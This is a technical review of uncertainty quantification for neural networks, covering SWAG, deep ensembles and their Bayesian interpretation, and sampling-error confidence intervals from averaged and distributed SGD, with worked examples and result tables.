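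The same experiments tested whether the correlations in the spread matter or only its size in each weight. For an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 2 on CoLA, the negative log-likelihood was 0.652 without SWAG. Using only SWAG's diagonal variances raised it to 0.675. Adding two deviation vectors lowered it to 0.390 and adding five lowered it to 0.362, but using more than five made no further difference. The directions in which the snapshots varied together carried nearly all the useful information, though part of the improvement may come from scale. If the diagonal-only version kept SWAG's factor of one half, it had only half the measured variance.

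On LLaMA-2-7B, however, Dubovik and colleagues got better results by computing curvature. They fitted SWAG and a Laplace approximation to cores of rank 64. Both improved on the network they started from:

| Task | Before SWAG | After SWAG | Before Laplace | After Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.91 | 0.74 | 1.16 | 0.66 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.97 | 1.46 | 1.30 | 0.97 |

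These figures are also negative log-likelihoods. On ARC-Challenge, the calibration error was still 20.5 points after SWAG, compared with 7.9 after Laplace. Dubovik and colleagues used nearly identical initial training for the two methods, but ran it to a local minimum for Laplace and only to the region around one for SWAG. They conclude that choosing a robust Bayesian method matters for large models.

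The learning rate may have contributed. Dubovik and colleagues collected snapshots at a tenth of the rate training had reached, while Onal and colleagues used half the highest fine-tuning rate. In the theory of plain SGD, the variance of the snapshots is proportional to the learning rate, so such different rates would produce very different posteriors from the same data. Neither group used the formula for η* to set its rate.

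Other researchers have applied SWAG to different small parts of large models. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes a version for language models made of many specialist subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks which experts handle each piece of text. After the router is fine-tuned, training continues at a high constant learning rate, and SWAG collects only the router's weights, which consist of one vector per expert. At prediction time the model samples several routers and averages their routing probabilities. The uncertainty therefore covers the choice of expert but not the experts' own weights, which stay fixed.

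*Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) uses SWAG and MultiSWAG on LoRA adapters as baselines for a method that randomizes the attention step of a trained model. In all 20 paired runs, the attention method produced narrower prediction intervals than SWAG. Its calibration distance was also lower, by 0.021 on average, even though SWAG used temperature scaling and the attention method did not. SWAG's averaged prediction was more accurate, by 0.012 on the paper's accuracy score.

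## The case that independently trained networks represent the posterior

A SWAG Gaussian describes the region around one minimum of the loss, but the posterior may have a separate peak, or mode, around each of many minima. If networks in different modes fit the training data equally well but predict differently elsewhere, a single training run misses much of the uncertainty. The simplest way to reach several modes is to train several networks from different random starts.

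### The deep ensemble recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned this idea into a standard method:

1. Make the network output a probability distribution and train it on a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as the negative log-likelihood.
2. Train M networks separately, each on the full data set, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The recommended default is M = 5.
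3. Average the predicted probabilities.

For a numerical outcome, network m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². The ensemble's mean is the average μ̄, and its variance is

(1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)².

The left-hand sum measures the randomness the networks predict in the outcome, and the right-hand sum measures how much their predictions differ. If two networks predict 3 and 5, each with variance 1, the ensemble predicts 4 with variance 2, and half of that variance comes from the difference between their predictions.

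Statisticians usually build ensembles with the bootstrap, which trains each model on N examples drawn with replacement from the original N. Each model sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their networks worse, so they trained every network on the same data. The spread of a deep ensemble therefore comes only from the random starts and the order of the batches. This spread can reflect the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data only if different starts lead to different solutions consistent with the data.

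Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented the method as an alternative to Bayesian inference. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is right and averages over the possible settings because nobody knows which one it is. They described an ensemble as combining several models into a more powerful one.

### The argument from separate modes

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, dispute the contrast between deep ensembles and Bayesian methods. They argue that because the members of a deep ensemble share one architecture and one training objective, they should converge on the same solution as the data accumulate. The posterior does the same, whereas true model combination would keep the models distinct.

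They also argue that a good Bayesian prediction does not require posterior samples. The goal is to estimate the average prediction over the posterior, and an extra weight vector improves the estimate only if its prediction differs from those already included. If predictions hardly change within a mode, fifty samples from that mode give an estimate little better than one sample does, and adding a network from a new mode helps much more than adding samples from the same one.

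Suppose the posterior has two modes of equal probability, and networks in one give an event a 90% chance while networks in the other give it 10%. The correct Bayesian prediction is 50%. Averaging any number of networks from the first mode gives 90%, but averaging one network from each mode gives 50%. The argument depends on the modes having similar probability. If the first mode holds four fifths of the posterior, the correct prediction is 74%, which is closer to the 90% from that mode alone than to the 50% from the two-network ensemble.

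Wilson and Izmailov tested the claim on a small regression problem, using 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow sampler, as a stand-in for the exact posterior. An ensemble of 50 networks came close to the sampler's predictions, including its wide uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data. A single Gaussian with all weights independent was far too confident in those gaps, and drawing more samples from it did not help. This is good evidence that sampling several modes can approximate the posterior better than sampling one. But the problem had only one input, and the Gaussian was a crude one that left out the correlations SWAG keeps.

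### Different starts reach different functions

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested whether separate training runs find different solutions. They trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and measured how often two sets of weights gave different labels to the same image. Snapshots from one run largely agreed with each other. Networks from different starts disagreed much more, and by about the same amount for every pair.

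They also sampled new weights around a finished network in four ways: dropout, which switches off random units; a diagonal Gaussian fitted to recent snapshots; a low-rank Gaussian fitted to the same snapshots; and steps in random directions. The samples made predictions similar to those of the run they came from.

Networks can disagree simply because they are inaccurate, so Fort and colleagues compared methods at equal accuracy. If two ten-class classifiers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 19% of images. Independent runs disagreed less than this but came closer to it than any of the four local methods, and their advantage was larger on the harder data sets CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

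To test unfamiliar inputs, they gave photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the networks' disagreement with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which equals, up to a scale factor, the epistemic uncertainty that Duffield and colleagues compute from entropies.

| Source of the copies | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
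| Snapshots of one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian (rank 5) | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

The independent runs disagreed two and a half times as much as the snapshots. This comparison may be somewhat unfair to SWAG, because Fort and colleagues generally lowered the learning rate during training, whereas SWAG keeps it high.

Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the batch order separately. Both made the networks differ, but the starting weights mattered more. They also repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate within a single run so that it would escape from each solution, but the solutions it found were still less diverse than those of independent runs.

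"Mode" is a loose word for these solutions. The loss rises sharply along a straight line between two independently trained networks, but earlier researchers had found curved paths of low loss between every pair they tried. Fort and colleagues confirmed that predictions change along such a path even though the loss does not. The posterior may therefore be one connected region containing many functions, rather than a set of separate peaks. This makes little difference for predictions, and Fort and colleagues use "mode" to mean a distinct function.

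### How often each mode appears

Even when copies learn different functions, those functions can appear in proportions that don't match the posterior. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) proves that under gradient descent with very small steps, the chance that a copy ends at a given minimum equals the chance that its random starting point lies in that minimum's basin of attraction. That chance depends on the starting distribution and the shape of the basins.

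The posterior weights the modes differently. By the Laplace approximation, the probability around a minimum θᵢ with Hessian Aᵢ is proportional to

p(θᵢ) exp(−N L(θᵢ)) / √|Aᵢ|.

If a one-weight model has two minima with equal loss and equal prior density but curvatures of 4 and 0.04, the posterior puts ten times as much probability around the flatter one. An ensemble weights them equally if half of the starts lead to each. Differences in loss matter far more. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a difference of 0.001 in mean loss multiplies the posterior ratio by e⁵⁰, before accounting for the widths of the minima. Strict posterior weights could therefore give one member of a small ensemble nearly all the weight, so the equal weights of a deep ensemble depart substantially from Bayes' rule.

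Wild and colleagues also place ensembles within variational inference, which turns Bayesian inference into an optimization over distributions. One looks for the distribution Q over weights that minimizes

N ∫ L(θ) Q(θ) dθ + λ KL(Q ‖ prior).

The loss term pulls Q towards weights that fit the data, and the KL term keeps it close to the prior. With λ = 1, the best Q is exactly the posterior. With λ = 0, nothing keeps Q spread out, and the best Q puts all its probability on the lowest minimum. A deep ensemble performs gradient descent on the λ = 0 objective, with each network as one particle of Q. The ensemble doesn't generally reach even that optimum, since some networks get stuck in higher minima. Wild and colleagues conclude that a deep ensemble is not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense.

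Duffield and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by starting from samplers. Fold the prior into L and let a copy follow

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2T) dW,

where T is a temperature that sets the strength of the added noise. In the long run the copy's distribution is proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T). At T = 1/N this is the posterior. For the earlier one-weight example with 100 examples and A = 4, the variance around the minimum is T/A = 0.0025, as it should be. At T = 0 the noise vanishes and only gradient descent remains. An ordinary deep ensemble is then a set of parallel sampling chains at zero temperature, with the last state of each chain kept. Real runs also contain gradient noise, but the usual lowering of the learning rate removes most of it by the end.

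Both groups propose fixing this by adding the noise back to every copy. Wild and colleagues found that this changes little in practice. On eight regression data sets, they compared plain ensembles, ensembles with noise, and ensembles with noise whose members also repel each other. Plain ensembles and ensembles with noise each had the best negative log-likelihood on three data sets, and ensembles with both noise and repulsion had it on two.

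An experiment on a toy loss with 2,000 minima suggests that noise restores the width of each mode but cannot, in any realistic training time, correct how often each mode appears. Of the 20 copies released, 16 ended up alone in their minimum whichever method was used. The noise moved each copy slightly around its own minimum, but never to another.

Researchers still disagree about whether to call the method Bayesian. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) sets out assumptions under which ordinary ensembles are approximate Bayesian inference. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), ensembles still lack the formal justification that traditional Bayesian methods have.

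### Sample-then-optimize: an exact version for linear models

For a model that is linear in its weights, one change to the training makes every copy an exact posterior sample. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the construction. Let the prior be a Gaussian with mean zero and variance γ² for each weight, and let the observation noise have variance σ². For each copy:

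1. Add fresh Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every target, giving ỹₙ.
2. Draw a weight vector θ̃ from the prior.
3. Find the θ that minimizes Σₙ (ỹₙ − xₙᵀθ)² + (σ²/γ²) ‖θ − θ̃‖².

Researchers call this "sample-then-optimize" because the randomness comes first and ordinary training does the rest. With one weight, the minimum is at

θ = (1/P) (Σₙ xₙỹₙ/σ² + θ̃/γ²), where P = Σₙ xₙ²/σ² + 1/γ².

The noise in the targets contributes Σₙ xₙ²/σ² to the bracket's variance, and the prior draw contributes 1/γ², for a total of P. Dividing the bracket by P divides its variance by P², which leaves 1/P, the posterior variance. The mean also matches the posterior mean, because the added noise and the prior draw both have mean zero.

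Consider a model with two weights and three examples, all with inputs (1, 0), and set σ² = γ² = 1. The examples determine the first weight fairly well but give no information about the second. The table gives the variance of each weight across many copies of the model.

| How the copies differ | Variance of the used weight | Variance of the unused weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.25 | 1 |
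| Noisy targets and a prior draw | 0.25 | 1 |
| Prior draw only | 0.0625 | 1 |
| Noisy targets only | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Random starts, with weight decay | 0 | 0 |
| Random starts, no weight decay | 0 | variance of the starts |

The last two rows are ordinary ensembles. They leave out the noise in the data, so every copy reaches the same value for the used weight. Without weight decay, the unused weight stays where it started, and its random starting value acts as an accidental draw from the prior. Weight decay pulls the unused weight to zero in every copy, which removes the remaining spread. Real networks are not linear, so their copies can also differ by reaching different minima.

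Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, use the prior draw without noisy targets, which they call anchored ensembling. In their general Gaussian analysis, the copies have the right average but usually too little variance, as in the table (0.0625 instead of 0.25). The variance is exact for weights that the data never use and for groups of weights that can compensate perfectly for one another. Pearce and colleagues argue that neural networks contain many weights close to these cases.

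For networks, Osband and colleagues prefer to draw a whole random function. Each copy is the sum of a trainable network and a second, randomly initialized network that never changes, and training fits the sum to the data. The copies agree where there are data, and elsewhere each partly follows its own random function. This no longer samples the posterior exactly, because the model isn't linear. *A Computational Framework and Implementation of Implicit Priors in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2025) reports the same limitation for physical measurement problems, where the technique samples the posterior directly only if the problem is linear and Gaussian. In non-linear problems, it supplies candidates that a further step accepts or rejects.

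### Very wide networks

A very wide network behaves almost like a linear model. Each of its many weights moves only slightly during training, so the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀. Write g(x) for the gradient of the output at input x with respect to the weights, taken at θ₀. The dot product Θ(x, x′) = g(x)ᵀg(x′) is the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how much training on x′ changes the prediction at x. In the limit of infinite width, training on squared error turns the random starting function f₀ into

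f(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (f₀(X) − y),

where X stands for the training inputs and y for their targets. This is the mean of a Bayesian posterior that assumes noise-free targets and has f₀ as its prior mean. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization in Wide Neural Networks*, show that a penalty added to the training objective accounts for noisy targets.

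Each copy therefore starts from its own function f₀, which is something like a draw from a prior. The copies can be posterior samples only if the covariance of these starting functions matches Θ. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain that the covariance of f₀ equals only the part of Θ that comes from the last layer of weights. Training also changes the earlier layers, which contribute the rest of Θ, so the starting functions have too little variance. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) restates the result that the distribution of an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks has no posterior interpretation as it stands.

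He and colleagues add the missing variance to the ordinary ensemble. For each copy, they draw a fresh set of random weights θ* with the last layer set to zero. They then train the sum of the copy's network and the fixed function g(x)ᵀθ*. In the infinite-width limit, every trained copy is an exact posterior sample. When the targets are noisy, the method also perturbs them and penalizes movement away from the starting weights, much as in the linear construction. He and colleagues prove that in the same limit the modified ensemble never has less predictive variance than the ordinary one, so the ordinary ensemble is overconfident by this standard.

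They tested the theory on 20 points in two clusters, using networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. Only the modified ensemble's variance matched the exact posterior, and the ordinary ensemble was too confident away from the data. But the theory covers networks whose weights barely move during training, and practical networks often change their internal features substantially. For those networks, the theory proves neither that the ordinary ensemble is overconfident nor that the modified one matches the posterior exactly.

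### Why the weight covariance of separate runs means little

The predictions of independent networks can be compared directly, but their weights cannot. Consider a network with one input, two hidden units and one output,

f(x) = v₁ tanh(w₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₂x),

and list its weights as (w₁, w₂, v₁, v₂). The copy (3, 1, 1, −1) computes tanh(3x) − tanh(x). Swapping its two hidden units gives (1, 3, −1, 1), which computes exactly the same function. Yet the two weight vectors are a distance of 4 apart, and their spread S gives every weight a variance of 2. Their average, (2, 2, 0, 0), outputs zero for every input. Anyone who read S as a posterior covariance would see great uncertainty where the predictions agree completely.

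Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. The small network then has eight equivalent weight vectors. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, a number with 1,167 digits.

Perfect posterior sampling would not solve this problem. With a Gaussian prior that treats all units alike, the posterior puts the same probability around each of the eight equivalent vectors. Across all eight, the variance of each input weight is 5 and that of each output weight is 1. More data would narrow each mode without bringing the modes closer together, so these variances would never approach zero. The formula (NA)⁻¹ describes the width of one mode, and the covariance across modes is almost no help in estimating that width.

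This also limits what one can learn from the angles between networks' weight vectors. Fort and colleagues found that the weight vectors of independent runs are nearly orthogonal, but two random vectors with ten million entries typically have a cosine of about 0.0003. Networks that compute the same function could also have nearly orthogonal weights. Snapshots of one run and workers in Local SGD mostly avoid this problem because they start from shared weights and normally keep their hidden units in the same order.

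### Matching the units

One can try to put the units of two networks in the same order before comparing them. Weight matching scores every pair of units, one from each network, by the similarity of their weights or of their responses to the same inputs, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score and reorders one network to match. If the copy (3, 1, 1, −1) has a near-twin, (1.2, 2.8, −0.9, 1.1), swapping the twin's units gives (2.8, 1.2, 1.1, −0.9), and the variances of the four weights drop to 0.02, 0.02, 0.005 and 0.005.

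In a network with one hidden layer, standard algorithms find the best pairing exactly. In a deep network, reordering the units in one layer also reorders the inputs of the next, so the usual procedure goes through the layers repeatedly and may stop at a pairing that is not the best overall.

The larger difficulty is that separate runs learn different functions, so a unit in one network may have no counterpart in the other. Matching will still pair it with some unit. Matching also uses the ordering that brings the networks closest together, which tends to make the remaining spread too small. The estimated spread would therefore depend on the matching rule as well as on the posterior.

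The case for independently trained networks is based on the spread of their predictions. One runs all M copies on an input x and compares their outputs, which don't depend on the order of the hidden units. With only five copies, the estimated variance at a single input is noisy.

### MultiSWAG

Ensembles cover several modes but treat each as a point, while SWAG describes the width of only one. Wilson and Izmailov combine them in MultiSWAG. They train M networks from different starts, fit a SWAG Gaussian to each run and approximate the posterior by the mixture

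q(θ) = (1/M) Σₘ N(θ; θ̄ₘ, Σₘ),

where θ̄ₘ is the average of the snapshots in run m and Σₘ is their SWAG covariance. They draw 20 weight vectors from each Gaussian and average all the predictions. Five runs then mean 100 passes through the network for each input. By their account, training takes no longer than for an ordinary ensemble. A cheaper version, MultiSWA, keeps only the M averages.

The covariance of the mixture is the average of the Σₘ plus the covariance of the centres θ̄ₘ. Each Σₘ is computed from snapshots whose units are in the same order, so it is meaningful within its own run. The covariance of the centres has all the problems of the two-unit example, but MultiSWAG never uses it, because it draws each sample from a single Gaussian.

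Fort and colleagues found that sampling within modes and training from several starting points bring complementary gains, as the mixture would suggest. In Wilson and Izmailov's tests on blurred CIFAR-10 images, MultiSWAG had a lower negative log-likelihood than a deep ensemble with few training runs. With many runs, it kept a clear advantage on the most heavily blurred images. Its Gaussians add the width that zero-temperature training removes. But like an ordinary ensemble, it gives each run the same weight, 1/M, regardless of how much posterior probability lies around it.

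## The case that the spread measures the sampling error of averaged weights

Statisticians usually describe uncertainty as how much the fitted weights would change if they were refitted to a fresh sample of data. This sampling error also has a covariance, but defining it requires no prior. The fitted weights estimate θ*, which here means the weights that minimize the expected loss over the whole population the examples come from. A 95% confidence interval for one weight comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain that weight's value in θ* for 95% of fresh samples. On this view the useful copies are averages of weights, because averages along a training run vary in nearly the same way as refitted weights.

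### Averaged SGD and the sandwich covariance

Ruppert in 1988, and Polyak and Juditsky in 1992, worked out the distribution of the average of all the weights along an SGD run. The derivation for one weight takes a few lines. Suppose each step uses one fresh example, and let eᵢ = θᵢ − θ* be the error after step i. If the loss is quadratic, the gradient at step i is Aeᵢ₋₁ + ξᵢ, where ξᵢ is independent noise with variance C. The update is

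eᵢ = eᵢ₋₁ − η(Aeᵢ₋₁ + ξᵢ),

and rearranging it gives

Aeᵢ₋₁ = (eᵢ₋₁ − eᵢ)/η − ξᵢ.

Now average both sides over n steps. The differences cancel in sequence, leaving only the first and last errors:

Aē = (e₀ − eₙ)/(ηn) − (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ.

The first term on the right shrinks like 1/n and the second only like 1/√n, so after many steps the noise term dominates. The average error ē is then about −(1/(An)) Σᵢ ξᵢ, with variance C/(A²n). With D weights, this variance becomes the sandwich covariance A⁻¹CA⁻¹/n, which does not depend on the learning rate.

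Most losses are only approximately quadratic, so their gradients contain a term in eᵢ² that does not average to zero. With a constant learning rate, this term leaves a permanent bias. The general theorem therefore uses a decaying rate ηᵢ = ηi^(−α), with α above ½ so that the bias shrinks faster than the random error, and below 1 so that the steps stay large enough for the effect of the starting point to fade.

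### When this equals the posterior covariance

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical Inference for Model Parameters in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that C = A when the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model is correct, because both matrices then equal the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one example reveals about the weights. The sandwich reduces to A⁻¹/n, the smallest variance an unbiased estimator can have. This is why averages over one pass can match the posterior, provided the prior is weak and the data plentiful.

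If the model is wrong, the posterior and sampling standard deviations can differ a great deal. The model in the earlier one-weight example, with 100 inputs of size 2, assumes that the observation noise has variance 1. Suppose the variance is really 9. A is still 4, so the posterior standard deviation remains 0.05. But C is now 36, so the sampling standard deviation is √(36/(16 × 100)) = 0.15. Across refits to new data, the weight would vary three times as much as the posterior standard deviation implies.

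The sandwich gives the right sampling variation even when the model is wrong, which is the main argument for it. But Su and Zhu (2018), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Online Learning and Stochastic Approximation*, warn that under a wrong model the interval may capture a number with no useful interpretation. They suggest a prediction interval instead, √2 times as wide, which covers the estimate that the same procedure would produce from a fresh data set. This interval is meaningful whether or not the model is right. A narrow interval still does not guarantee a good estimate, because the estimate may be biased.

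The posterior and the sandwich also disagree when the data are too few to outweigh the prior. If the data leave a weight completely undetermined, A has no inverse and the sandwich does not exist, while the posterior for that weight is the prior.

### Estimating the covariance from one run

The spread of the weights at individual steps can't be used to estimate the sampling error of the averaged weights, because it depends on the learning rate. Chen and colleagues propose two alternatives.

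The plug-in estimator approximates A and C with running averages of the second derivatives and of the gradients' outer products, then puts these estimates into the formula. It requires computing the Hessian, storing D² numbers and inverting a matrix, which takes time proportional to D³.

The batch-means estimator needs only the weights. It cuts the run into consecutive blocks, discards the earliest one, averages the weights within each of the others and computes

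(1/B) Σₖ nₖ (θ̄ₖ − θ̄)(θ̄ₖ − θ̄)ᵀ,

where B is the number of blocks kept, nₖ is the length of block k, θ̄ₖ is its average and θ̄ is the average of all of them. Long blocks are nearly independent of each other. As the learning rate falls, the run takes longer to forget where it was, so the blocks have to grow. With α near ½ their end points follow the squares, for instance steps 100, 400, 900 and 1,600. *On the Utility of Equal Batch Sizes for Inference* (2023) instead makes the case for equal blocks, the usual choice in Markov chain Monte Carlo.

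Batch means converges slowly because it uses only the weights. With α near ½, its error falls roughly as n^(−1/8), while that of the plug-in estimator falls as n^(−1/4). Halving the error therefore takes about 256 times as many examples with batch means and 16 times as many with the plug-in estimator. In simulations with 100,000 examples and 5 to 200 weights, Chen and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from the plug-in estimator covered the true weight 94% to 96% of the time. With about 18 blocks, batch means covered it 92% to 94% of the time in linear regression and 89% to 91% in logistic regression. Intervals built from the true sandwich covariance covered it only 87% to 89% of the time in linear regression. Even 100,000 examples were too few for the limiting formula to describe the average accurately.

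Lee, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Robust Online Inference with Stochastic Gradient Descent via Random Scaling*, avoid estimating the covariance at all. For one weight, their method computes

V = (1/n²) Σₛ [Σᵢ≤ₛ (θᵢ − θ̄)]²,

a measure of how far the running sum of deviations strays from zero. V never settles on the variance, however long the run. It stays random, but the ratio of the average's error to √(V/n) has a known distribution. The 95% interval is θ̄ ± 6.75√(V/n), where the familiar multiplier would be 1.96. The multiplier is so large partly because V is on average only a sixth of the variance it stands in for. The calculation updates at every step and needs one V per weight. In the simulations of Lee and colleagues, the intervals were robust to changes in SGD's settings.

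An older approach, from Fang, Xu and Yang's *On Scalable Inference with Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), uses actual copies, updating many randomly perturbed SGD runs alongside the main one as an online version of the bootstrap. The spread of the perturbed runs estimates the sampling error, but each copy adds the computation of another run.

### A tree of runs

Su and Zhu's method, HiGrad, produces several copies from a fixed amount of data. It starts with a single SGD run, splits it into several branches that continue on different data, and may split each branch again. Each path from the root to a leaf gives one averaged set of weights.

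Suppose a training run has 12,000 examples and splits in two, and each branch splits in two again. The root uses 4,000 examples, each of the two branches 2,000 and each of the four leaves 1,000. Every path is 7,000 steps long, compared with 3,000 if the four runs had been separate from the start. Longer paths matter because short runs can end far from the minimum, and then all the estimates share a bias that does not show up in their spread.

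The four estimates are correlated because their paths share data, but the correlation follows from the shape of the tree. If each path's average weights its three segments equally, two leaves on the same branch have a correlation of 3/7, and two on different branches have 1/7. HiGrad corrects for this correlation and builds an interval from the t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian because the standard deviation is estimated from only a few values. Su and Zhu prove that with the best weights, which are equal in this tree, the final estimate has the same limiting variance as one averaged run on all the data, so splitting loses no accuracy in the limit.

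HiGrad can also give intervals for predictions rather than weights. Su and Zhu show why this is useful with a logistic regression that predicts from census records whether someone earns over $50,000. They trained it 500 times, with 25 passes through the data each time. For a fair proportion of people with predicted probabilities near 50%, the probability varied so widely between runs that the decision could change.

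### Independent workers

If M workers never communicate, the statistics become simple. Zhu, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *High Confidence Level Inference is Almost Free using Parallel Stochastic Optimization*, give each worker its own N/M examples and let it average its own weights along the way. The final estimate of a weight is the grand mean of the M averages, and the interval is

grand mean ± t(M−1) · s/√M,

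where s is the standard deviation of the M averages and t(M−1) is the multiplier from the t-distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose four workers end with averages of 0.52, 0.47, 0.55 and 0.50 for some weight. The grand mean is 0.51 and the standard deviation s is 0.0337, so the standard error s/√4 is 0.0168. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18, which gives 0.51 ± 0.054. If eight workers split the same data, they might end with 0.44, 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.58. Each has half as much data, so their averages vary more, and s rises to 0.0490. The standard error is almost unchanged at 0.0173 because the total data is the same. But the multiplier falls to 2.36, and the interval narrows to 0.51 ± 0.041.

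With a fixed amount of data, extra workers help only by improving the estimate of the standard error. For a 95% confidence interval, the multiplier is 12.7 with two workers, 4.30 with three, 2.57 with six and 2.09 with twenty, and it never falls below 1.96. More workers also leave less data for each, so their averages are further from Gaussian. Zhu and colleagues recommend about six workers, and in their simulations any number from three to eight worked well. More workers are useful at higher confidence levels. At 99.9%, the multiplier is 12.9 with four workers and 5.41 with eight.

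This method needs no estimate of the full covariance matrix, so it also avoids the rank problem described earlier. Four copies give almost no information about the covariance of a million weights, but they are enough for a valid interval along any one direction chosen in advance. The spread of the worker averages estimates A⁻¹CA⁻¹/(N/M), which is M times the covariance of their grand mean. So even when C = A, treating these averages as posterior samples given all N examples would overstate the variance by a factor of M.

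Zhu and colleagues compared the method with random scaling on linear and logistic regression, with 10,000 repetitions. The method's coverage approached the nominal level faster, and its advantage grew with the confidence level. The exception was logistic regression with 20 weights and little data, where dividing the data among six workers hurt coverage at first. The method's intervals were slightly longer than those from random scaling.

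### Workers that synchronize

The t-interval assumes the workers are independent, but in Local SGD they are not. They share the errors in their common starting weights, so the differences between them reflect only the last τ steps. At a fixed learning rate, those differences stay the same size as the run processes more data, while the sampling error keeps shrinking. An interval computed from them would not measure the sampling error of the averaged weights.

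The information is still there in the sequence of synchronized averages. Li, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Estimation and Online Inference via Local SGD*, take one synchronized average per round and average these over all rounds. They prove that the result is asymptotically Gaussian. For equally weighted workers with the same data distribution and one example per step, its covariance is

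ν A⁻¹CA⁻¹/(Mt),

where t is the number of steps each worker has taken. Mt is the number of examples processed, so apart from ν this is the covariance for a single run on all the data. The workers may even have different data distributions, and the limiting covariance then uses the covariance of their combined gradient noise.

The factor ν depends on the schedule:

ν = (average of τ over rounds) × (average of 1/τ over rounds).

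The factor ν is 1 if every round has the same length and larger if the lengths vary, because a plain average over rounds gives a short, noisy round as much weight as a long one. For a run with one round of 1 step and one of 9 steps, ν is the mean length, 5, times the mean reciprocal length, 0.556, or about 2.8.

This lets the workers communicate less and less often. If the interval in round m grows like log m, ν stays 1 and the fraction of steps with communication falls to zero. If the interval grows like m^β, ν is 1/(1 − β²). With β = ½ and 10,000 rounds, the workers communicate on about 1.5% of steps and the variance rises by a third. Li and colleagues present every β below 1 as allowed, but the conditions they list appear to be stricter. With an effective learning rate (η times τ) that falls like m^(−α), the conditions require β to be below both 2α − 1 and 1 − α, so β must be below ⅓ whatever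 α is.

They tested the theory on 10 workers fitting a linear regression with 5 weights, where each worker's data came from a different true model. The table gives results for nominal 95% intervals over 1,000 repetitions, each with 40,000 steps per worker.

| Steps in round m | Plug-in coverage | Plug-in length | Random scaling coverage | Random scaling length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 0.028 | 94.8% | 0.036 |
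| 5 | 93.1% | 0.034 | 96.9% | 0.049 |
| log₂(m + 1) | 93.8% | 0.049 | 98.8% | 0.076 |
| m^(1/3) | 93.6% | 0.051 | 98.0% | 0.074 |
| m^(1/2) | 93.8% | 0.073 | 96.6% | 0.093 |
| m^(2/3) | 93.6% | 0.091 | 90.0% | 0.093 |

Coverage of the plug-in intervals stayed close to 95% on every schedule, although α was 0.505 and the last three schedules were well outside the conditions. Coverage with random scaling was too high on most schedules and clearly too low on the last. The confidence interval was 24% longer with 5 steps per round than with 1, although ν should be 1 whenever the number of steps per round is constant. The difference comes from a warm-up period of single-step rounds over the first 5% of the data, which raises ν to about 1.53 and lengthens the interval by a factor of √1.53, or 1.24.

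### Results from 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues held the number of workers, M, fixed. Bonnerjee, Karmakar and Wu (2025), in *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning*, let M grow and bound how far the averaged weights are from Gaussian. With the sandwich as the covariance, their bound is proportional to √M (t^(½−α) + t^(α−1)). The best choice, α = ¾, makes it proportional to √M/t^(1/4), which goes to zero only if M grows more slowly than √t. After 10,000 steps, the threshold is on the order of 100 workers. Simulations showed the same transition.

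The theorem of Bonnerjee and colleagues keeps τ constant. *Gaussian Approximation and Multiplier Bootstrap for Federated Linear Stochastic Approximation* (2026) gives error rates for an increasing number of local steps, but only for linear problems. It builds intervals with a bootstrap instead of an estimate of the limiting covariance. *Federated Learning of Quantile Inference under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) applies the same kind of self-normalization as random scaling to Local SGD estimates of quantiles when workers must add noise to protect their data. *Online Statistical Inference of Constrained Stochastic Optimization via Random Scaling* (2025) extends random scaling to problems whose weights must satisfy constraints.

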